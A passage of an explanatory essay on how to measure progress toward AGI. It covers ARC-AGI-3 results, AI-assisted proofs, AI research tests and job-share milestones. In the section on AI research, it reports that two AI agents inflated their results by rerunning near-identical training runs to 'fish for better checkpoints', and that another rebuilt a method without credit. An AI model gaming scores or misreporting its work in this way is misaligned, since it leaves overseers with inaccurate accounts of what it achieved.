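| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | Probably Provider Adapter |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | Provider Adapter |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | Standard |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% | Not stated |
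| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% | Not stated |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% | Not stated |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.2% | Not stated |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored the same on ARC-AGI-1 and almost the same on ARC-AGI-2. On the games, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. A different harness might explain some of this gap, but even if Inkling's score tripled, as GPT-5.6's did on the public games, it would still be below 8%.

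Two explanations fit these results. Practice on ARC-style puzzles may have raised the puzzle scores without making the models better at learning new things, which is the danger the foundation described. The games also require abilities that the puzzles don't, such as exploring, choosing a goal and remembering hundreds of moves, so a model could be good at working out rules from examples and still fail at the games. Under either explanation, a score above 95% on ARC-AGI-1, which was designed to measure the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks, no longer predicts whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game.

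### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline only includes people who completed the level, so Astra did better than the typical successful player. Leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even once it could win.

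The comparison has weaknesses. ARC Prize paid testers a bonus for finishing games, so they had little reason to save moves, and people can often press a key faster than they can think about the move. But the models did not know how they would be scored either. People have a clearer advantage on cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

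Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. It developed a compact notation for each game's objects, rules and plans. In the game s5i5, where the player changes the length of coloured mechanisms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". This is a plan for three changes in order, with 8 and 10 standing for colours. Another note, "rotate=(49,18)", recorded the position of the rotation control. ARC Prize had seen other models develop such notation, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

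With a third harness that allowed it to run code, Astra also wrote its own software. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Opus 4.7, by contrast, kept a false theory of ka59 after a lucky win.

Marcus has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, meaning explicit descriptions of objects and rules that a system can manipulate. In the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes his reaction to Astra. Marcus wrote that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance", and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and uses such models. According to gleem, he still wants to see more evidence. The notation uses familiar parts such as coordinates, equals signs and short commands,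 so writing it need not have required generalising beyond the training data. But the rules it describes were new, and Astra had to find them by playing.

### Practice on similar games

A reader commenting on Alberto's article objects that developers beat such tests by building large collections of similar games to prepare their models. The reader argues that this defeats the purpose of the tests, because intelligence means coping with completely new situations.

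Developers could have trained their models on similar games, since they have been able to study the 25 public games since March, and OpenAI used them in its harness experiments in July. ARC Prize's evidence about colour codes suggests that developers' training data included material from the earlier tests. In its report on Astra, however, ARC Prize neither presents evidence of training on similar games nor rules it out.

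The usual reply is that the scored games aren't public. ARC Prize designed them to differ from the public ones, with little overlap in their rules, and requires developers to agree not to keep data from the tests. But testing a commercial model means sending the games to its developer's servers. The foundation acknowledges that this could lead to limited leakage over time, which is why it calls the games semi-private.

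ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games. The comparison is hard to interpret because ARC Prize's documents conflict on which set is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the private games as significantly harder, while the current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Once a model scores 99.9%, there is also little gap left to examine.

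Keeping the games secret makes it unlikely that a model memorised the solutions, but a model could still have practised exploring grids with hidden rules and several levels. The ARC Prize competition gives an idea of how far such preparation can go. Entries run offline, so the games can't leak through a company's servers. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. It ran a compressed open Qwen model on a single graphics card, with a time limit of nine hours. The system tests hypotheses about a game in short bursts of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Frieder did not train its weights on the test games, so it had to learn their rules as it played. By Chollet's distinction,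 the games were new to the system, but its developer knew their format in advance and built it accordingly.

The same may be true of Astra. Its results are good evidence that it can learn many different sets of rules within one format, which is roughly what Chollet calls broad generalisation. They are weaker evidence about how it would do in formats that nobody has prepared for. The best time to test this is when a format first appears. Models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it was new, though the harness that deleted their reasoning probably contributed. ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in early 2027, will require new ideas rather than the use of known ones. The first scores of models finished before its release will be more informative than those of models released six months after it.

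ARC Prize regards Astra as "meaningful progress towards generalization" but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had already warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, unlike most of the real world.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Researchers at Google tested whether a system that learns strange games in fewer moves than people also gets easy questions right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same reasoning.

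The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. On this measure, the same five averaged 85.8%. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 96.8% on a single try to 83.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's from 97.8% to 92.4%.

Some drop is inevitable when one mistake in 16 counts as failure. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of getting each answer right, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because it tended to keep getting the same few questions wrong. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the family. Among the 12 best models, most families with any mistakes had them on just one of the four questions. The models therefore usually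 had the skill being tested, but got one version wrong because of some detail in it.

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. ARC-AGI-3 sends each screen to the model as text, so a model can make these errors and still score nearly perfectly on the games. In another 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Marcus collected mistakes of this kind in 2025, and they still occur, but they made up less than 1% of all answers here.

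On the original questions, a person answering once was right 90.8% of the time, lower than the best models' scores on a single try. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had failed and at least three out of four people had solved, which affects both figures. They did not ask people the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

People and models also did badly on different kinds of question. In the larger set from which Kelly and colleagues selected their questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' least accurate tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this uneven profile strange intelligence. Because of it, a model's mistake in counting objects is poor evidence about whether it can learn a new game.

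## What new proofs and inventions show

The designers of a puzzle or game know its solution, so a model may have trained on something similar. A model can't have memorised the solution to an open problem in mathematics, because nobody has found one. But a new result can still come from an old method, as when a calculator multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. A discovery is good evidence of strong generalisation only if much of the method was new too.

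Chollet's generalisation difficulty, the share of a solution that a system still lacks after training, gives a strange answer for proofs, though it seems like a natural measure. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A program of a few lines could list every possible text in order of length, run each one through Lean, and stop at the first valid proof. It would eventually find a proof of anything provable in Lean. Chollet's measure counts the length of programs and ignores their running time, so by this measure a system that starts with a proof checker has almost nothing left to invent. In practice, the program would need far longer than the age of the universe, because nothing guides its search.

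### Hassabis's test

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that requires a new idea as well as a new result. According to the 2026 article *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he said, "that would be AGI". He has also asked whether a system that plays Go like a world champion could have invented Go. In both cases the system has to come up with the theory or the game, whereas a system asked to prove a famous conjecture is given the statement to prove.

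The cut-off date affects how much the system has to invent. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that someone in a small closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time in one geometry, and mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces. The system would still have to realise that gravity could be a form of curvature, and then find the right equations. With a cut-off of 1904, it would have to invent special relativity as well.

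Physicists could easily recognise a correct answer today, but the system would have little to check its own ideas against. One of the best clues in 1911 was the orbit of Mercury, which rotates by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's equations later gave this figure without adjustment, but the astronomer Asaph Hall had already matched it in 1894 by changing the 2 in Newton's inverse-square law to 2.00000016. A machine that tried formulas until one fitted Mercury would find Hall's long before Einstein's. The Moon's motion ruled out Hall's law, but the machine would not discover this by checking Mercury alone. A new game is even harder to check, since people might have to play it for years to learn whether it is as good as Go.

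An independent researcher, Hla, tried a version of the test on a model restricted to old text. Some of the model's answers came close to modern physics, but Hla judged them to be "sophisticated plausibility matching rather than genuine physical intuition". The result is weak evidence about what a leading model could do, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now train on. A success would also need careful checking, because later editions and modern footnotes can end up in a collection of old books, and graders who know the right answer may read it into a vague one.

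Real discoveries avoid both problems, because nobody knows the answer in advance and the model can train on everything up to the present.

### A proof that nobody can read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people had ever written in Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

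The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous result of the autumn, but it is hard to use as evidence about generalisation, partly because a human expert guided the work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge had Claude start with an easier version of the problem, then directed it to a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas, though he says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof also has no readable version. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Until someone extracts the main ideas, nobody can compare them with those already in the literature.

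### Results that experts did not expect

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis involved less human help. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition has a form such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every combination of values takes 2ⁿ attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Under this hypothesis, better algorithms could reduce the exponent, but not below cn.

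OpenAI and Anthropic both proved in October 2026 that there is no such limit. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out constants and smaller factors, it is:

2^(n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c, but it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and about 0.13 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The discovery therefore has no practical use as an algorithm, but it removes an assumption behind many other results in computer science.

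According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens in the process, about as much text as a hundred long books.

This result is also harder than most to explain as imitation of the literature, since much of it assumed the hypothesis. The same is true of two results from OpenAI. One is a way to multiply n-digit binary numbers in fewer than n log n steps. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, notes that most of the other surprising results in OpenAI's October release "were at least supposed to be true", but that experts widely believed n log n was the best possible. Harvey, who helped discover the n log n method, finds the new bound plausible.

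The other concerns ω, the exponent in the roughly n^ω steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices. The school method gives an exponent of 3, and Volker Strassen reduced it to about 2.81 in the late 1960s. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the true value was 2. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. People had posed the question, but the system had to find the answer as well as prove it. This partly meets Hassabis's demand for systems that form their own conjectures.

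People soon found simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within days. About a month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them. The step from known mathematics to a refutation was therefore fairly short, yet nobody had found it in 27 years. A problem can be close to the training data, because little is missing, and still be extremely hard to solve. Mazor and Pass had the advantage of knowing a refutation existed.

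### Old and new ideas in VP ≠ VNP

Experts have said more about which ideas were old in the proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 23 November. The problem compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows of a 2 × 2 grid are a, b and c, d, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n grid, each way of picking n entries, with exactly one in each row and column, gives a product. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half.

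The determinant's minus signs make it possible to compute it quickly, without working out every product. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that there is no quick way to compute the permanent, which lacks those signs. VP is roughly the class of polynomials that can be computed with no more than some fixed power of n additions and multiplications. VNP contains VP, and the permanent is one of its hardest members. VP ≠ VNP therefore means that no fixed power of n is enough for the permanent.

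Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)) operations, leaving out a constant in the exponent. This equals n^((log n)^(1/3)). When n is 2²⁷, log n is 27 and its cube root is 3, so the bound is n³. When n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, it is n¹⁰. The power grows with n, so the bound eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

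Fortnow identifies three main ingredients of Anthropic's proof in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), all of which build on known ideas:

- Strassen's asymptotic spectrum is a theory for comparing multi-dimensional arrays of numbers when one combines many copies of them. The proof uses a variant of it to divide the problem into two cases.
- A rank argument deals with one case. Arguments of this type usually turn each polynomial into a matrix and show that a small calculation can't produce a matrix with enough independent rows.
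- Diagonalisation deals with the other. Georg Cantor used this method in the nineteenth century to construct a number that differs from every number on a list, by making it differ from the first in the first digit, from the second in the second digit, and so on. Complexity theorists use it to construct a problem that defeats every algorithm on a list.

The new parts seem to be the variant of Strassen's theory, the division into cases and the way the pieces fit together. Aaronson's first impression, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), is that both companies' proofs begin with a "highly nontrivial" form of compression and end with diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni's programme for attacking this kind of question with algebraic geometry, so the models did more than continue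 the best-known approach.

This is far beyond the small model in Sun and colleagues' experiments, which could rarely combine two skills it had practised separately. Whether it goes beyond the training data in a deeper sense is less clear, because the ingredients were in the literature. The similarity of the two proofs suggests that this literature already favoured the route, although no human had taken it. But human mathematicians also work mostly by adapting and combining known ideas, and Einstein relied on an existing geometry of curved spaces, so hardly any human work would count as strong generalisation if that required ingredients with no precedent.

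### Research without a proof checker

AI agents have done much worse at inventing machine-learning methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Epoch AI gave each of them 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, without internet access, and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one.

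On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the parts of the method that the task allowed. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, knowing that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 said the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The best of several noisy scores usually overstates a method's average performance. With ten runs and normally distributed scores, it will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. A proof checker doesn't have this weakness, because it rejects an invalid proof however many times it is run.

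Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up. Neither matched the original paper's results. This suggests that a lack of new ideas only partly explains the failures of Sol and Fable 5, and that carrying out the research is also hard.

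Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set agents a less clearly defined task. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each one. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

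The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper received 3 out of 4 for originality but 1 for clarity, and the other received 2 for originality but 1 for quality. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the human authors, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

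AI reviewers criticised the agents' drafts dozens of times and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. The scores are a rough guide, because there were only two papers and the graders knew that an AI had written the results. Kirgis and colleagues nevertheless describe both rejections as unambiguous.

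### How much depends on automatic checking

These successes and failures fit two explanations. AI may now generalise strongly, in which case the failures reflect older models or a lack of practical research skills. Or it may generalise strongly only where a computer can check the answer and each attempt takes few resources.

| Task | How people judged the result | Human part in the main ideas | Outcome |
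|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean | Alpöge guided the search | Proved |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lean | None in Anthropic's core algorithm | Refuted |
| VP ≠ VNP | Lean | Not stated | Proved |
| A better training method | Slow and noisy training runs | None | 15% of the human method's gain for Sol, no improvement for Fable 5 |
| Two open-ended research questions | Judgement of the original authors | None | Both papers rejected |

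Automatic checking allows developers to reward correct proofs on an enormous number of problems during training, so a system may have had a lot of practice at proving theorems before it attempts a new one. During a search, the system can also use automatic checking to determine which steps it can rely on and when to stop.

The second benefit can be very large. Suppose a proof depends on ten choices with ten options each. A system that only learns at the end whether the proof works has 10 billion combinations to try. If it learned after each choice whether it had chosen well, it would need at most 100 tries. Lean's feedback falls between these two cases, because it can confirm that an intermediate result is true but not that the result will help prove the theorem.

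Claude could not have found these proofs just by making many short attempts. If each complete attempt took 1,000 tokens, the 14 million tokens that Claude wrote would cover 14,000 attempts. Suppose a proof required ten correct choices, and random guessing got each one right 10% of the time. To expect one success in 14,000 attempts, a system that learned nothing between attempts would have to get each choice right about 38% of the time. A real proof involves far more than ten choices, so Claude must have had a good sense of which ideas were promising, even on a problem that nobody had solved.

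Even so, the models fail often. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) covers OpenAI's 6 October release of solutions to 372 open problems, less than 10% of those it gave its system. When a computer can check the answers, a failed attempt uses only computing time. Otherwise, experts have to read an attempt to find out that it failed, which can be slow. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that, apparently, almost none of the proofs were yet understood by any human.

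Some evidence suggests that automatic checking is not the whole explanation. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network using links with the smallest total weight. Aaronson reports that they credit GPT-6.2 Astra with all the main ideas and say they then verified and simplified the work themselves. Astra also learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people, so it does not always need many attempts. Sol and Fable 5 failed at Epoch AI's task even though it had a measurable score. The explanation has to include how long each check takes and how reliable it is, since a training run takes much longer than checking a short proof and its score can vary by chance.

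The comparison is harder because Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while more recent systems produced the proofs of October and November. Models improved so quickly in 2026 that a few months of progress may explain part of the gap. The evidence so far supports strong generalisation within mathematics and theoretical computer science, but not across research as a whole. Harvey makes a similar distinction when he writes that a machine now does mathematical research far better than any human, "at least the part that involves 'solving hard problems'".

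### Tests that could tell the explanations apart

The simplest test would be to repeat both machine-learning studies with the models behind the autumn's proofs. Kirgis and colleagues plan to use GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers, but these are also older than the models behind the proofs. Each new round would need papers that the models have not seen, because Astra's knowledge of SDPO spoiled that comparison. If the newer models produced research that the original authors would accept, automatic checking would look much less important.

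Researchers could also give one model new mathematical problems, let it use the proof checker Lean on a random half, and have experts grade one submission per problem. A small difference between the halves would mean that the model can judge its own arguments. The model may still have practised with a checker during training, so it should also attempt tasks where such practice is impossible, such as designing an experiment or explaining an odd historical record.

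Developers already know how many attempts each success took, which is also useful evidence. Making many attempts would explain little of the success of OpenAI's system if it solved most of its 372 problems within a few tries. If it typically needed thousands, the results would depend heavily on being able to discard failures automatically.

Hassabis's test would show whether a system can form a good theory without being given the statement to prove. Physicists grading the test might read modern physics into vague answers. To prevent this, researchers could mix the system's proposals with real theories from the period, including forgotten wrong ones such as Hall's, and ask the physicists to rank them without knowing which came from the system. Physicists would recognise relativity even in a blind ranking, so less familiar discoveries would make better targets. If a system's proposals repeatedly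 ranked near the top, across several sciences and cut-off dates, that would be strong evidence that it can generalise without relying on a proof checker.

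## What a job-share milestone measures

A job-share milestone is a threshold for AI progress stated as a fraction of human jobs, tasks or paid work. One example is "AI that can do 95% of human jobs", which Goertzel was responding to. Many definitions of AGI refer to work, partly because most people know roughly what a job such as receptionist involves. The percentage is less exact than it sounds, because the same system could be far above or far below it depending on what one counts.

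### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing Turing's imitation game with an employment test. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes his suggestion that researchers measure progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably.

Nilsson took his example jobs from America's Job Bank, a database of vacancies. They include computer programmer, paralegal and proofreader, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. The test therefore covers physical skill and dealing with people as well as desk work. The Foresight Institute points out that one job on the list, housekeeping, includes Wozniak's coffee test. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes the employment test as even more demanding than Goertzel's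 "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as other students do and earns a degree.

Nilsson expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He replied that automating them all is what human-level AI means, since humans do all of them. His argument has a small gap, because no single human does all of them, though an ordinary person can learn a great many given time and a teacher.

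Nilsson wanted machines to have that ability too. In the same article he argued for building general-purpose, "educable" systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose system for each job. He returned to the theme in a 2008 lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, which opens with Turing's remark that we do not need endless different machines for different jobs because a single universal machine is enough. Nilsson's systems would be taught each new job, whereas Turing's machine would need a new program for it.

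His measure does not capture this preference, because a thousand narrow programs can score as well as one educable system.

### Every task or every occupation

Surveys of AI researchers have used similar milestones, and their wording has become stricter over time. In their 2012–2013 survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In later surveys, Katja Grace and colleagues redefined HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

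Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents about the automation of occupations. They defined an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour (FAOL) as the point when every occupation is fully automatable. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. They also told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

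Respondents gave much later dates for FAOL than for HLMI. Yet if an occupation is only a bundle of tasks, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

### OpenAI's definition and the Microsoft agreement

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" presumably means more than half. "Economically valuable" suggests weighting work by its value rather than by the number of people who do it, though the charter doesn't specify how to measure that value or whether physical work counts. Altman's 95%, at least as Goertzel recalled it, is a much higher threshold, and it is a share of jobs rather than of economically valuable work.

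This vagueness became a commercial problem because OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence and left OpenAI's board to decide when the company had built it. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

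Profit is easier to check than the share of jobs automated, but it depends on prices, costs and competition as well as on what the AI can do. A company that automated every job and sold the service at cost would never reach a $100 billion profit threshold. The oil company Saudi Aramco made more than that in 2022 alone.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. The arrangement lasted six months. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone and that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology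 progress". The payments therefore no longer depended on whether AGI had been reached when Brockman declared the AGI era in September.

### Choices behind the percentage

The definitions differ on more than the size of the threshold:

| | Employment test | HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | FAOL | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What one counts | Jobs | Tasks | Occupations | Economically valuable work |
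| Share required | All to pass, with the fraction as a measure of progress | All | All | Most |
| Quality | Acceptable | Better than human workers | Better than human workers | Better than humans |
| Cost | Not stated | Lower than human workers' | Lower than human workers' | Not stated |
| Physical work | Included | Included | Included | Not stated |

Counting wages instead of jobs can greatly change the result. Suppose an economy has ten occupations with equal numbers of workers. Nine pay $30,000 a year and the tenth pays $270,000. Machines that can do the nine lower-paid occupations can do 90% of the jobs, but those jobs account for only half of all wages.

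The share of jobs automated also depends on which year's jobs are counted. About 40% of American workers had farm jobs in 1900, compared with less than 2% today, largely because machines took over the work. Measured against the jobs of 1900, automation has already gone a long way. Counting today's jobs leaves out most of that progress, because the jobs that machines took over are no longer included. In an extreme case, machines could take over half of the jobs of 2025 while all the displaced workers moved into new occupations that machines could not do. The automated share would then be 50% of the jobs of 2025, but 0% of the jobs people held after the change. A milestone based on current jobs can therefore remain out of reach even as automation advances, while using a fixed year eventually makes the measure outdated.

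All four definitions concern what machines can do. The history of cash machines illustrates how this differs from what they actually do. According to The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?*, cash machines took over a task from tellers but also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers overall. The tellers spent less time counting notes and more on relationships with customers.

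Even a machine that is better than people at everything might not do everything. The Foresight Institute bases this argument on David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. For example, a machine might write ten reports or cook five dinners in an hour, while a person could write one report or cook two dinners. The machine gives up two reports for each dinner it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report. If machines are scarce, it makes sense for the machine to write and the person to cook. The person's advantage disappears once there are enough machines to do both. People's wages may also be very low. The Foresight Institute quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who describes a future in which machines do almost all jobs for less than a human needs to live on.

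This machine might not count as HLMI either. It cooks better than a person, but not more cheaply while its time is scarce enough to be expensive. A fall in the price of computing could bring the milestone closer without any change in what the machine can do.

### Ten occupations with ten tasks each

Whether a milestone counts tasks or jobs can matter more than any of these, even when all tasks and all jobs are weighted equally. Suppose an economy has ten equally large occupations, each with ten tasks that take equal time, and AI can do 90 of the 100 tasks. A job counts as automated only if AI can do all ten of its tasks.

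| Where the 90 tasks are | Share of tasks | Share of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine in every occupation | 90% | 0% |
| Scattered at random | 90% | About 33% on average |
| All ten in nine occupations | 90% | 90% |

A headline could truthfully call the first economy 90% automatable, counting tasks, or 0% automatable, counting jobs. The job share also wouldn't show how close those jobs were to becoming automatable. If AI learned the last task in every occupation at once, the share of jobs would jump from 0% to 100%, while the share of tasks would rise by only ten percentage points.

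The difference is larger at high thresholds. In a large economy where every occupation has ten tasks and the automated tasks are scattered at random, AI would have to do about 99.5% of all tasks before it could do 95% of the jobs. Altman's figure would then describe an economy with almost no work left for people. If AI did 95% of tasks instead, about 40% of jobs would still need a person for at least one task.

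Some evidence suggests that progress looks more like the first row of the table than the last. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how AI did on over 6,000 tasks. The tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. The paper distinguishes crashing waves, in which AI suddenly becomes good at a narrow set of tasks, from rising tides, in which it improves gradually across many. It found mostly rising tides. If the same is true of other work, the share of jobs automated will lag far behind the share of tasks automated for a long time and then catch up quickly. But the study covered only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, and the last tenth of a job may well be something else, such as visiting a building site or calming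 an angry customer.

### 47% and 9%

Two well-known estimates from the 2010s also differ because they treat tasks within jobs differently. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers had labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. A statistical model then used nine characteristics, such as how much originality or manual dexterity the work requires, to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations, and those above 70% were classed as high risk.

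In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn made a new estimate for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They kept the 70% cut-off, but used a survey of what individual workers do instead of a single description for each occupation. Only 9% of jobs were above the cut-off, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries.

Retail sales, one of the jobs on Nilsson's list, shows where the difference came from. Frey and Osborne gave it a 92% chance of automation, but Arntz and colleagues found that only 4% of retail salespeople did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact, both of which were hard to automate. Assigning one risk to the whole occupation puts all retail salespeople in the high-risk group, while looking at each worker's tasks removes most of them, because a few hard-to-automate tasks are enough to bring a job below the cut-off.

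Neither figure measured how many jobs machines had taken or would take. Both are also out of date as estimates of what is technically possible, because they were published before large language models could do much of the writing, programming and analysis that then seemed to need a person. They are still useful as a warning, because newspapers often quoted both as the share of "jobs at risk" and readers had no way to know why one was five times the other.

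### Freelance projects

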